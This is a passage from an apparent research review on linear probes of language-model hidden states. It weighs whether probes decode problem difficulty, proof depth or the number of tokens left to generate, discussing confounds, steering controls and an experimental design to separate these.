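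The controls were applied together, so we can't tell exactly what caused the drop. In Llama, neither entropy nor token count has much relation to difficulty, so topic is the most likely explanation. It is debatable whether topic should count as a confound, because if calculus problems really are harder than arithmetic problems, controlling for topic removes part of what the probe was supposed to predict.

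A test on a different dataset suggests that the probes don't rely on topic alone. Without retraining, their predictions correlated with the difficulty of 500 mathematics problems, with coefficients from 0.246 to 0.467. The average correlation within each of seven subjects was about the same, from 0.220 to 0.492. The probes therefore also responded to something related to difficulty within a subject, which could include prompt length.

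Lee and colleagues also changed the strength of attention heads that seemed to respond to difficulty, and compared the effects with those of changing randomly chosen heads and heads of similar activation size. The selected heads clearly beat both controls only when the aim was to lower the probe's prediction in the DeepSeek and Llama models. In Qwen2.5, the change meant to lower the prediction reduced it by 0.135, while the same change to random heads reduced it by 0.370. In the DeepSeek model, the change meant to raise the prediction increased it by 0.379, while the same change to heads of similar activation size increased it by 0.833. These results are more mixed than the paper's description of the control effects as much weaker or in the opposite direction. A proof-depth experiment that altered heads would also need controls matched for activation size.

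### Steps left or tokens left

A probe may also respond to the length of the text the model is about to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe was more accurate than always predicting the median.

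For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, the probe's average error during generation was 36.6 tokens. Always predicting the median gave an error of 70.2. A probe that estimated the total from the end of the prompt and then counted down gave 44.0, so the later hidden states added information. Probes trained on shuffled labels did little better than the median.

Some of this information is available from the text of the question alone. At the end of the prompt, always predicting the median total length gave an error of 58.7 tokens, and the hidden-state probe reduced it to 42.3. A regression on the prompt's length and words reduced it to 50.5, half of the probe's improvement.

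The estimate can also rise during generation. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by an average of 72.8. At other tokens in similar positions, it fell by 0.7. The rise might mean that the model's activations encoded a need for more work, but Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe could also have learned simply that a lot of text tends to follow "Wait".

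They then added the probe's direction to Llama's layer-24 states. The average response length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the sign and strength of the change, compared with 227 without steering. They did not test random directions, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

Any probe that seems to decode how many proof steps are left may instead be decoding how many tokens are left. If each step takes about ten tokens, three remaining steps and 30 remaining tokens are almost the same label. Comparing queries about the same theory doesn't remove this confound. "Fiona is nice" has depth 5 and "Erin is nice" has depth 1, so a model that writes out its proofs will usually write more for Fiona, and a probe could rank the two correctly from the expected length of the answer.

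To predict that Fiona's proof will be longer, the model must have some information related to depth. But that information could come from having learned which kinds of question tend to get long answers, without working through any of the rules. The probe would then be decoding a forecast of the proof's length instead of a deduction the model had already made.

Researchers can separate the number of proof steps from the number of remaining tokens by varying how many tokens the model uses for each step. If a terse style takes five tokens per step and a wordy style takes 25, a terse proof of depth 5 and a wordy proof of depth 1 both take 25 tokens. A probe should give different predictions for these proofs if it tracks steps, and the same prediction if it tracks remaining tokens. A simpler method is to ask for only "true" or "false", so that the answer has the same length at every depth.
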